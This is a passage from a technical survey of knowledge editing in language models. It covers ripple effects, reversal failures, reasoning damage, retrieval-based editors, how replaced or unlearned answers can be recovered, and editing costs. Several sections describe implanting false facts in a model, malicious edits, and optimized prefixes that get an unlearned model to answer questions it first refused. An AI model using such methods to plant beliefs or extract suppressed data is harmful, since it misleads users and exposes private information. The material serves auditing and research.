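BalancEdit's sharp boundary causes its own failures. One edit taught a model to recognize a single brain lesion, but the model missed it when the same patient's image contained a second lesion. Another edit correctly taught the model to report a lung consolidation on a patient's first scan. Three months later the patient was healthy, but the edited model reported the consolidation again. As with the question about the chancellor in 2023, the edit was applied to a date for which it was wrong.

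### Do the consequences follow?

Editors do much worse on questions about the consequences of an edit than on rephrasings. The RippleEdits test set from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* covers six kinds of related question, which *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists by name. For the chancellor edit, they could look like this:

| Kind | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
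| Logical generalization | Which country's government does Friedrich Merz lead? | Germany |
| Compositionality I | Which party does the chancellor of Germany belong to? | CDU |
| Compositionality II | Who is the chancellor of the country whose capital is Berlin? | Friedrich Merz |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the chancellor of the Federal Republic? | Friedrich Merz |
| Relation specificity | What is the capital of Germany? | Berlin |
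| Preservation | (after an edit that adds one name to a list) Who else is on the list? | everyone who was on it before |

The first four kinds test whether the edit spreads far enough, and the last two test whether it spreads too far. Sources disagree about which kind is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* reports the worst results on the two kinds of compositionality, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging. In the original 2023 tests, a simple in-context editor did best overall, but those tests applied one edit at a time and involved at most two steps.

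Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J did much better on two-step MQuAKE questions than on three- or four-step ones, whichever editor they used. Accuracy also fell when more of the facts needed to answer a question had changed.

A right final answer doesn't prove that the model used the edit. A model that still names Angela Merkel as Germany's chancellor will also answer "CDU" when asked for the chancellor's party. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also right. This check works only when the model writes out its steps, as in systems that split a question into subquestions.

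The position of the edited fact in the chain also matters. The party question uses the chancellor edit in its first step, and the prompt contains the word "Germany". The Berlin question uses the edit in its second step, and "Germany" never appears in the prompt, so ROME's key for Germany is less likely to form at the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two cases separately on GPT-J, with 240 questions of the first type and 359 of the second. It also tests each question's edited and unedited steps on their own, to distinguish a failed edit from a failure to combine two known facts.

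The largest gap is between recalling an edited fact in the direction it was edited and answering the reversed question. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces BAKE, a test set built from invented facts. One edit changes the answer to "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The edited model should then answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. In the current version of the paper, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit recalled 98.45% of the facts in the edited direction and 0.88% in reverse. Most editors did not even make the correct reverse answer more probable.

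The in-context editor IKE answered 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly on the same model. A model that has the edited sentence in its prompt can use the fact in either direction. Xu and colleagues caution that prompt length is limited and that IKE sometimes produced answers unrelated to the question.

Not all weight editing has this weakness. Guo and colleagues edited diffusion language models, which can use the words on both sides of a gap. Their editor writes each statement into the weights as two associations, one for each direction. On BAKE's reverse questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points.

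### Propagation and memory

GRACE edits hardly ever carry over to related questions. In Ren and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE's portability was 3.3% on zsRE, slightly below the unedited model's 3.7%. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, it was zero. For example, a question about the chancellor's party would usually fall outside the radius of the chancellor entry. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRACE memorizes queries without understanding them.

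However, separate entries don't have to prevent propagation. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on an invented network of facts and compared four designs. The models passed each query through the same layers either once or four times, with or without a shared memory that they consulted at three points while processing the query.

Niu then edited one fact at a time and asked two-step questions that depended on it. The results include only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and edits that worked on the direct question. The table gives the share of two-step answers that changed correctly, as a range over five training runs.

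| | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Looped | 4–30% | 78–92% |

Every run with a memory did better than every run without one. In the looped design with memory, Niu found that this was because the model used the same memory location whether it looked a fact up directly or needed it as the second step of a longer question. An edit to that location therefore reached both uses.

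Precision depended on how finely the memory was divided. In that design, an edit changed about 1.5% of unrelated facts in a held-out set, but 5% to 50% of the facts stored in the same part of the memory. When Niu cut the number of parts from 128 to 13, edits still propagated, but less well.

This suggests why GRACE and MeLLo behave so differently, although Niu tested neither. Both keep separate entries, but GRACE consults its entries at only one layer, so the model cannot search them again if it needs a fact in a later step. MeLLo searches its text memory again for every subquestion. The comparison is only an analogy, because Niu's models learned to use their memory during training and Niu makes no claim about ordinary language models or retrieval systems.

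### Damage to reasoning

Locality tests ask about other facts, but an edit can also harm abilities that have nothing to do with facts. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, and then gave it five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was:

| Editor | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.5% | 50.7% | 0.0% |
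| MEND | 53.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5% | 53.9% | 53.1% |

After 100 edits, the average score on three broader tests of science and general knowledge fell from 54.2% to 52.9% with AlphaEdit and again fell to zero with ROME. Ren and colleagues write in their abstract that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, but they acknowledge in the body of the paper that their AlphaEdit results are an exception.

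They also offer a theory of how a small change to one matrix could do such wide damage. It starts with the hidden states that one layer produces for *n* sample inputs. These hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. For each principal direction u_k, the singular value σ_k measures the amount of variation, and the usual size of the signal in that direction is σ_k/√n. An edit shifts the hidden state by Δh, and c_k = u_kᵀΔh is the part of the shift that lies along u_k. The relative change is then

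$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an edit shifts the hidden state by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the usual signal has size 10 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second, the relative change is 0.001 in the first and 10 in the second, so the edit is much larger than the usual signal in the second direction.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

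- The model has many directions with very small σ_k, a condition called dimensional collapse. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect to be useful.
- The principal directions stay roughly the same during editing.

If successive edits all push in the same direction, the relative change after T edits is T times the change after one. The third assumption fails as edits accumulate, because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the actual damage worse than the formula predicts.

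The main difficulty is that R_k measures the size of a change and not its importance. The model may use no information from a direction with almost no signal, and a tenfold change there would then be harmless. Ren and colleagues accept that a large R_k does not by itself mean failure, so they report how R_k correlates with editing performance. For ROME, larger values went with worse scores on all four metrics, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant relationship. The reported p-values correspond to only nine measurements per editor, and R_k and performance could be correlated simply because both get worse with every additional edit.

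Ren and colleagues' measurements after a single edit are harder to reconcile with their theory. In the DeepSeek model, R_k exceeded 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions at nearly every layer they measured. At layer 10, the average was 332 for each of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Yet the same model still solved mathematics problems almost as well as before after ten ROME edits or 100 AlphaEdit edits. A measure that is equally high for all three editors can't explain why one destroys reasoning and another preserves it. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems the right status for it, and the damage is real whether or not the hypothesis is correct.

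### Is the comparison with retrieval fair?

SCR had the best average score in every sequential test of factual edits that Ren and colleagues ran, including those on two larger models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B, but other methods beat it on some individual metrics. When they edited Qwen3-14B one fact at a time, ROME gave the new answer to 68.5% of the edit prompts and SCR to 49.3%. On one dataset with Llama-2-7B, GRACE had a locality score of 24.7% and SCR 11.6%. SCR also became less reliable as its memory grew, falling from 97.0% with 10 stored facts to 84.8% with 1,000 on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the paper's five authors also developed SCR.

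One objection is that SCR takes an easier test. It reads the new fact in its prompt, while a weight editor has to make the model recall it. Ren and colleagues responded by adding SCR's retrieval step to the other editors. After the full set of zsRE edits, Llama-3.1-8B scored:

| System | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit alone | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| AlphaEdit with retrieval | 81.9% | 72.2% | 26.8% |
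| WISE with retrieval | 66.3% | 56.2% | 27.9% |
| SCR, base weights unchanged | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% |

Adding retrieval greatly improved AlphaEdit, but the combination still did worse than retrieval alone. The largest loss was in portability, so the altered weights seem to have made the model worse at reasoning from the text in its prompt. ROME with retrieval reached 84% reliability after 10 edits but fell to 0% after 100, by which time the model could no longer use any text. These results give an operator who can use retrieval little reason to edit the weights as well.

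The tests on events are a less even comparison. Each event involves several people or attributes. SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received separate triples that Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o produce from it. AlphaEdit scored 14.2% on questions about the events and SCR scored 53.0%. Some of that gap may come from information lost in the conversion.

### Better fine-tuning

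A second reply is that the comparison left out the best weight editors. Ren and colleagues included FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer, and its reliability on Llama-3.1-8B was zero. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame results like this on the training order. Researchers who edit models by fine-tuning usually train on each edit until the model has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to earlier ones. The model over-learns each edit, and later edits interfere with earlier ones. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model goes through the whole list of edits several times in small batches.

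Yang and colleagues found that restoring the ordinary order substantially improved editing. They also chose better layers to train and called the resulting method LocFT-BF. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for edits made up of longer passages of text. Its adjusted version of fine-tuning, FT-UKE, stayed accurate as the batch grew from 1 edit to 100, while a version based on AdaLoRA, another fine-tuning method, lost accuracy quickly.

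Ren and colleagues tested neither LocFT-BF nor FT-UKE, so their results don't show that SCR would beat a well-tuned version of fine-tuning. Training on the whole list of edits, though, requires having all of them at the start. When a new correction arrives, the operator either trains on all the edits again or trains on the new one alone and risks the same interference as before.

### Null-space methods

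AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to directions that other facts hardly use. In Ren and colleagues' tests, it was the only weight editor that still worked well after more than 1,000 edits. It also left mathematical reasoning almost unchanged, but they measured reasoning after at most 100 edits. By the end of the full set of edits, almost none of the edited model's answers to unrelated queries matched the base model's word for word.

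AlphaEdit also depends heavily on the model and its settings. Ren and colleagues varied the coefficient that limits the size of each update and measured reliability on zsRE:

| Model | Coefficient | One edit at a time | Sequential editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 86.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 51.2% | 0.0% |

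The coefficient that was better for single edits was much worse for a long sequence. Mistral-7B ended at or near zero with both coefficients. On a second dataset, even Llama-3.1-8B reached only 19.8% after sequential editing with the better coefficient and 0% with the other. An operator who adopts AlphaEdit based on published results would therefore have to repeat the tests on their own model, with as many edits as they expect to make.

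## Can the replaced answer come back?

A memory-based editor leaves the old answer, "Olaf Scholz", in the base weights. It stays hidden from users only while the memory is attached and the router picks the right edit. A weight editor has no router that could miss a query, but it may only make the old answer harder to reach, in which case the right input can still produce it.

### Missed queries and detached memories

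Suppose a memory-based system receives a query within an edit's scope. Let *m* be the chance that the router misses it, *p* the chance that the base model then gives the old answer, and *q* the chance that the old answer appears even though the router selected the edit. The overall chance of the old answer is

$$P(\text{old}) = m\,p + (1-m)\,q$$

SERAC sends selected queries to a separate counterfactual model, so *q* is close to zero and nearly all the risk comes from misses. Its classifier missed 14.5% of hard in-scope questions. If the base model gave the old answer to 90% of those, about 13% of all hard in-scope questions would get the old answer.

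With in-context editing, the base model itself answers, so *q* can be much larger. For example, Youssef and colleagues' reversal tokens restored more than 80% of the original answers in Llama-3.1-8B while the edit was still in the prompt.

The old answer can also return in EREN, the notebook system of Chen and colleagues. If the model wrongly classifies the note about Merz as irrelevant, it answers "Scholz" from its weights.

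Detaching the memory raises *m* to 1 for every edit at once. An operator could do this by accident, for example by restarting the base model without its wrapper or giving a customer the weights without the cache.

A router can even miss the exact edit prompt if other text comes before it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* compared reliability on Llama 3 8B with and without task instructions in front of the question:

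| Editor | Question alone | Instructions first |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% |

Teacher forcing inflates these scores, but the drops are still informative. Instructions at the start of the prompt change the last token's vector, which can move a query outside the radius of its GRACE entry. An operator might avoid much of the loss by creating the entries with the deployed instructions in the prompt, but would have to recreate the entries whenever the instructions changed. Not every adaptor editor is this fragile, since WISE lost only slightly more than the two weight editors.

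### Ordinary text before the question

Weight editors lost five or six points to neutral instructions, but they lose far more when the preceding text is related to the old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set called CHED to measure this. It adds short sentences to place before the edit prompts in 21,782 CounterFact records.

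One record changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The sentence before the prompt may contain the old answer, as in a remark that he started playing basketball in high school, or it may contain only a related term, such as FIBA, the international basketball federation. Park and colleagues favoured rare terms close in meaning to the answer because these disturbed the edits most.

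They counted an edit as successful only if the model's reply, up to 50 tokens long, contained the new answer and did not contain the old one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the success rates were:

| Sentence before the edit prompt | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 86.5% |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4% | 80.1% |
| Mentions the new answer | 93.6% | 84.0% |
| Mentions a term related to the old answer | 72.7% | 71.0% |
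| Mentions the old answer | 46.4% | 50.5% |

Across all seven methods compared, a sentence containing the old answer reduced success by an average of 38% of its original value in Llama 3 and 40% in Mistral.

Part of this drop is weak evidence of what remains in the weights. The scoring rule fails any reply that mentions basketball, including one that correctly gives soccer as Jordan's sport and adds that he used to play basketball. Models also tend to repeat words that appeared shortly before in the text. The unedited Llama 3 met the same criterion for 40% of the prompts when the preceding sentence mentioned the new answer, compared with 1% when there was no preceding sentence. So the model may answer "basketball" only because the word is in the prompt.

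The sentences with related terms are better evidence because they don't contain the old answer. If "basketball" appears in the reply, it has to come from the weights. The effect was larger when the sentence came from the user. In a separate test with shorter replies, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% when a sentence with a related term preceded the prompt and 73.9% when the same sentence was in the user's turn. With an unrelated sentence in the user's turn, it was 87.4%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. For the chancellor edit, a user who first mentions the SPD or Scholz's years as mayor of Hamburg could make "Scholz" more likely.

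Park and colleagues also propose an editor, CoRE, that prepares each edit with distracting text in front of the prompt and penalizes differences between the resulting hidden states. On Llama 3, it raised the success rate from 46.4% to 55.4% when the sentence contained the old answer, and from 72.7% to 83.1% when it contained a related term. A MEMIT variant called EMMET scored 78.0% on the first test, but the model's average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9 to 7.4, so resistance to distracting text may just mean that an edit has overwhelmed everything else in the model.

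CHED doesn't allow a fair comparison with text memories. Park and colleagues tried IKE, but it succeeded on at most 1% of the 1,000 edits under their criterion, so they left it out of the main results.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tried to bring the old answer back by putting one of three texts before the edit prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME and 52.8% after MEMIT. With the question, the rates were between 34% and 39%.

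These figures don't show how often users would see the old answer, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND revert. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select prompts, but it still had the highest reversion rate with the summary, despite its near-perfect score on the edit prompt itself.

### Suppressed or erased?

An edit could stop the model from saying "Scholz" by erasing the association between Germany and Scholz, or by leaving it in place and adding a stronger signal for "Merz". The model gives the same reply to the edit prompt in both cases, and the difference appears only when something weakens the new signal.

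Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT add a signal stronger than that of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the new answers averaged 87% after ROME edits and 61% after MEMIT edits. According to their analysis, later attention layers give the edited layer's output so much weight that it outweighs the original fact. Their mask removes the excess attention but leaves the feed-forward paths, which still carry the original fact. This would also explain why edits rarely change the answers to related questions. The rise in probability was much smaller in Llama 3.2, so GPT-2 XL may be an extreme case.

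Xie and colleagues found that late attention layers can also have the opposite effect. When distracting text brought the old answer back, certain attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) were adding it at the end of the prompt. Switching those heads off in a ROME-edited Llama 3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. Since the distracting text named the old answer, the heads may have partly copied it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights.

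A test that avoids this problem has to recover old answers without supplying them. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called MEMENTO. It leaves the edited weights unchanged and learns one short prefix that goes in front of every question. Baser and colleagues trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts whose old answers they knew, then tested it on 1,000 others, so it could not contain the answers to the test questions.

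They tried five weight editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They counted an old answer as recovered if the edited model's top prediction matched the one from before the edit.

| Form of the prefix | Average recovered | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned input vectors | 80.07% | 72% and 86% |
| Ordinary text | 49.0% | 43% and 56% |

Prefixes of learned vectors also worked on editors they had not been trained on, with average recovery rates between 74% and 83%, so an auditor would not need to know which editor was used. Using the vectors requires access to the model's internals. Finding the text version also requires fuller access, but after that it works through any interface that accepts a prompt. Training also relies on the pre-edit model's answers, so an auditor who has only the edited model could not repeat the experiment as it stands.

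The result is strong evidence that old answers can return, but weaker evidence that they had stayed intact in the weights, because the same prefixes also improved unedited models. Averaged over all settings, factual recall in these models rose from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. The prefixes must therefore do something other than lift the suppression caused by an edit.

Some of the gain came from the form of the replies, because the models gave the answer straight away more often with the prefix. Under a stricter rule, which accepted only replies that began with the reference answer, recall rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, and the gap between the two scores shrank from about 15 points to 4. That still leaves a real gain of 19 points on the more lenient score. Baser and colleagues suggest that the models contained these facts but did not retrieve them under ordinary prompting.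 The prefix might also make a model better at guessing the answer from other information it contains. For example, a model that had lost the fact that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French could still infer it from her name or her films.

Baser and colleagues found that in MEMIT-edited models, the prefix changed the keys at the edited layers, which reduced the update's contribution by 82% in GPT2-XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. But the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough to bring back the old answer. They accept that successful recovery doesn't prove the old knowledge is intact in any particular place. A better control would be a model trained without the fact. If the prefix produced the answer there too, that model must have guessed it.

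Whether the model stored the old answer or worked it out matters little to an auditor who wants to know if users could see it again, but it matters a great deal to an operator who has told a regulator that the information is gone.

### Challenges and further training

A user can also dispute the new answer during a long conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treat the fact as true. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

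They then challenged the model by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. With the system prompt, the model had used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly even before these challenges, often changing one aspect of a fact without the rest. False facts taught through synthetic documents mostly survived, except those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

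An edit in the prompt can therefore fail even when the router works perfectly. The results with synthetic documents also show that not all changes in the weights have this weakness. But AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage, because Slocum and colleagues had to break descriptions several paragraphs long into single-sentence claims for it. A true correction such as the one about Merz might also withstand argument better than a falsehood, since fewer facts in the model contradict it.

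Operators often continue to train a model after editing it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning frequently weakens earlier edits, especially when the model is smaller or the training updates all its parameters. Training data rich in facts made the loss worse. When an edit was lost, the model sometimes gave a third answer instead of returning to the old one. An auditor who tests only for the old answer, "Scholz", would miss this failure.

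Fine-tuning the base model doesn't change the lines in a text memory, though the model may follow them more or less closely afterwards. Fine-tuning is more likely to disrupt adaptor editors, because their keys and thresholds depend on the original model's hidden states, which fine-tuning changes. A query that used to fall within a GRACE entry's radius may then fall outside it.

### Models that never learned the facts

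All the systems described so far start from a model that learned the old answer in training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead train a model from the beginning to keep specific facts in a database. The design is also called Limited Memory Language Models.

They first mark facts in the training text. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, they mark the date as the result of a database lookup for the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date". During training, the model learns to write the lookup, but its errors on the returned value don't count towards the loss, so training does little to make it memorize the date. When the trained model writes a lookup, the system finds the closest matching record and inserts its value into the text. The released database contains 54.6 million facts.

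Deleting a fact from such a system should mean deleting its record. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether that is enough, using the released model with 382 million parameters. They asked each question under three conditions:

- FULL: the record is in the database and the model can look it up.
- DEL-ON: the record and all its known aliases are gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
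- DEL-OFF: the record is gone and the model cannot search at all.

A correct answer under DEL-OFF must come from the weights. If the answer is correct under DEL-ON but not under DEL-OFF, the model must have used another record to produce it.

Across 12,228 deletions, counting each wording of a question separately, the weights supplied the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 13 times. Neighbouring records were a larger problem. Raeesi and Roed tested the released database and four kinds of small database that they had built themselves:

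| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, search on |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain record per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under aliases | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Extra records with the same subject but other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Extra records that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last kind of database, deleting the record for the capital of the United States left another record that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of "Government of United States". The model retrieved that record and gave the deleted answer. It had answered only about a third of these questions correctly with the full database, so its 13.6% accuracy after the deletions was still about two-fifths of the original rate.

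One setting probably made this worse by returning the closest record even when none was similar enough to the lookup. A system that returned nothing in such cases might reconstruct fewer deleted answers but miss some legitimate lookups.

The 0.11% figure also covers only the six ordinary ways of asking that Raeesi and Roed used, from direct questions to fill-in-the-blank sentences. They did not try a learned prefix like MEMENTO's. The model was small and had learned to look such facts up, so with the search off it may have failed to give facts that a stronger method could extract.

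The low leakage doesn't extend to a memory added to an ordinary model. The Limited Memory model's training discouraged it from learning the facts. Llama's training rewarded it for predicting "Olaf Scholz" wherever the name appeared, and adding a SERAC cache in 2025 doesn't undo that training. If an auditor switched off the memory in both systems, the Limited Memory model would usually fail to answer, while Llama would name Scholz. The finding about neighbouring records is more general, because any system that searches by similarity can find a second record that leads to the deleted answer.

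### Who can change or detach the memory?

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, more than the model, determines what the system forgets. Access to the memory is therefore a separate issue from the router's accuracy. Someone who can start the base model without the router could get the replaced answer even if the router never missed a query, and strict access rules don't help when the router fails to recognize a paraphrase.

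Anyone with permission to write to the memory can change the model's answers. They could delete the line about Merz, replace his name, or add a false line about another subject, and a hash of the base weights would still match. If the system stores users' corrections automatically, every user has some of that power. Permission to detach the memory also matters, and different people may hold it, such as the engineers who deploy the model or a customer who receives a copy of the weights.

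An edit in the weights is copied with the model file, so nobody can leave it out by accident. Removing it on purpose means replacing or altering the file, which a hash check would reveal. But if the original model is public, this protects only the operator's own service, because anyone can download the original weights and get "Scholz" from them.

### Which uses tolerate a residue?

If an ordinary update leaves a small trace of the old answer, the problem is one of accuracy. Scholz's time as chancellor is public, so a user who occasionally gets his name instead of Merz's has received an outdated answer, as happens with any model between updates. The operator can set an acceptable error rate and test against it. Erasing the old answer completely would do harm, because the model needs it for questions about who was chancellor in 2023.

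If an edit is meant to remove private data, such as a person's address, a single successful recovery can be enough to cause harm, so a 95% average success rate for the edit is little reassurance. A memory-based editor on an ordinary model is a poor choice for this purpose because the address remains in the base weights, and anyone who detaches the memory can ask the model for it. The recovery results make ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit doubtful choices as well.

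Information can also come back after a model is trained to forget it. Xie and colleagues took 50 targets from an unlearning test set and trained a Llama 3.2 model to forget each one. For 26 of the targets, they found questions that the model refused to answer at first but answered with the original information once they added specially optimized text.

Baser and colleagues note that retraining without the data gives the strongest guarantee, but it is too expensive to do for every request. A model that never learned the data and looks it up in a database comes closer to a practical solution, if the administrator also finds the neighbouring records.

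Being able to recover the old answer is useful when someone has planted a false one. An auditor who suspects a malicious edit could use a prefix like MEMENTO's to see what the model would have said before the edit. The auditor would still need to check the recovered answer against an outside source, since about one in five were wrong in the tests.

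## What does each approach cost to run?

Running an edited model takes time for each edit, extra time on each query, storage, and engineering work to serve the system. All four are small compared with what retraining requires. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that training LLaMA, a 2023 model, took 21 days on 2,048 GPUs and cost more than $2.4 million. Weight editors do most of their computation when an operator makes an edit, while memory-based editors do more of it when a query arrives.

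### Making an edit

Ren and colleagues found that editing takes longest when the method changes parameters, less time when it stores hidden states, as GRACE does, and the least time when it only saves text.

Hartvigsen and colleagues timed 1,392 successive edits to GPT2-XL:

| Editor | Average time per edit |
|---|---|
| DEFER (a variant of SERAC) | 0.07 s |
| GRACE | 0.13 s |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 s |
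| MEND | 0.63 s |
| ROME | 0.64 s |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all earlier edits | 23.4 s |

The gap in editing time is wider on a larger, newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ren and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit, which changes the weights, and 0.00 seconds for SCR, which stores edits as text. AlphaEdit took the same time per edit in sequences of 100 and 1,000 edits, which makes sense because its running total of earlier keys stays the same size.

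These times exclude preparation. SERAC needs two trained networks before the first edit and MEND needs one, while AlphaEdit needs a sample of Wikipedia keys for each base model. Nafee and colleagues trained DR-IKE's retriever with Llama-3.1-8B in five rounds of about 1,460 seconds each, or roughly two hours in total on one modest GPU. They also note that gradient-based editing can take far more GPU memory than answering questions, citing about 60 GB for MEND on T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters.

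Updating the facts that follow from an edit can multiply the computation needed. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) looks up related facts in a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) and writes those into the weights as well. For the chancellor edit, it could add "The party of the chancellor of Germany is" with the answer "CDU". GPT-J scored 14.5% on questions that take several steps with K-Edit, compared with 8.1% with MEMIT, but one correction becomes several edits, and the editor has to find a separate value for each.

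### Time added to each query

A weight editor adds nothing here, because the edited model has the same size and structure as the base model. For memory-based editors, the published measurements mostly come from older models:

| Editor | Base model | Edits | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC, question outside the scope | T5-large | 10 | 92 ms (base model: 87 ms) |
| SERAC, question inside the scope | T5-large | 10 | 31 ms (base model: 87 ms) |
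| SERAC, fact-checking | BERT-base | 10 | 19 ms (base model: 7 ms) |
| GRACE | T5-small | up to 5,000 | 1.32 times the base model's |
| WISE-Merge | Llama-2-7B | up to 3,000 | about 3% longer |
| WISE-Retrieve | Llama-2-7B | 3,000 | about 7% longer |

SERAC is faster than the unedited model on questions within the scope of an edit because the small counterfactual model answers them without running the base model. If a share *p* of questions is in scope, the average time is 92 − 61*p* milliseconds, so SERAC is faster overall only when *p* exceeds about 8%. In most deployed systems, far fewer queries than that would concern an edited fact.

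For fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues used the slower cross-attention classifier, and ten edits added 12 milliseconds. If the delay grew in proportion to the number of edits, 1,000 edits would add 1.2 seconds, although the delay would be shorter on a GPU that compared the query with many edits at once. The embedding classifier avoids most of this growth.

GRACE's slowdown stayed constant as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares a query with all the keys in a single operation. Hartvigsen and colleagues expect this to hold until the codebook no longer fits in memory. The 32% slowdown was measured on T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters, and is probably a poor guide to larger models. GRACE searches its codebook at one layer regardless of the model's depth, so the search should take a smaller share of the time in a deeper model.

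Wang and colleagues found a constant delay for WISE-Merge, while the delay for WISE-Retrieve grows as it accumulates side memories.

### Storage

Mitchell and colleagues report that SERAC's cache takes about 3 KB per edit. The other figures below are estimates for one 11,008 by 4,096 feed-forward matrix of Llama-2-7B, at two bytes per number. The GRACE estimate assumes that each edit has its own codebook entry.

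| What the operator stores | One edit | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC: a line of text | 3 KB | 3 MB |
| GRACE: a key, a value and a radius | 30 KB | 30 MB |
| A separate LoRA adapter of rank 8 | 240 KB | 240 MB |
| WISE-Merge: one side memory | 90 MB | 90 MB |
| Weight editor | nothing extra | nothing extra |

GRACE therefore needs less space than WISE-Merge until it has about 3,000 entries. Wang and colleagues give 0.18 GB for the side memory because they count four bytes per number. That is 0.64% of the model's size, but they measured a 4% increase in GPU memory. A weight editor needs no extra space to run, apart from any checkpoints the operator keeps for undoing edits.

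None of these amounts is large compared with a model of about 14 GB. The networks that come with an external memory can take more space than the edits. In question answering, SERAC raised GPU memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 GB, an increase of about half a gigabyte, which is the space about 170,000 stored edits would take. In fact-checking, where the base model was small, it raised GPU memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 GB. SCR used about 31 GB whether it held 100 statements or 1,000.

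### The break-even point on Llama-3.1-8B

Ren and colleagues compared SCR and AlphaEdit directly after 1,000 edits, on A800 GPUs and with replies of 50 tokens:

| | Time per edit | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.00 s | 1.75 s |
| AlphaEdit | 14.07 s | 0.83 s |

The paper's main text defines query time as a multiple of the base model's, but the figures in this comparison must be in seconds, because a separate table lists the same times for SCR in seconds. AlphaEdit's figure of 0.83 also makes little sense as a multiple. Its edits don't change the model's size, so the multiple should be about 1.

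SCR saves 14.07 seconds on each edit and then loses 0.92 seconds on each query, so the two methods have used the same amount of time after

$$\frac{14.07}{1.7516 - 0.8305} \approx 15$$

queries per edit. This counts every query the system receives, including those that have nothing to do with an edit, because SCR searches its memory each time. With 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit needs about 3.9 hours of editing, and SCR uses up the same time after some 15,300 queries. A service with 100,000 queries a day would pass that point before the first day was over, and SCR would then go on costing it more than 25 extra hours of processing every day.

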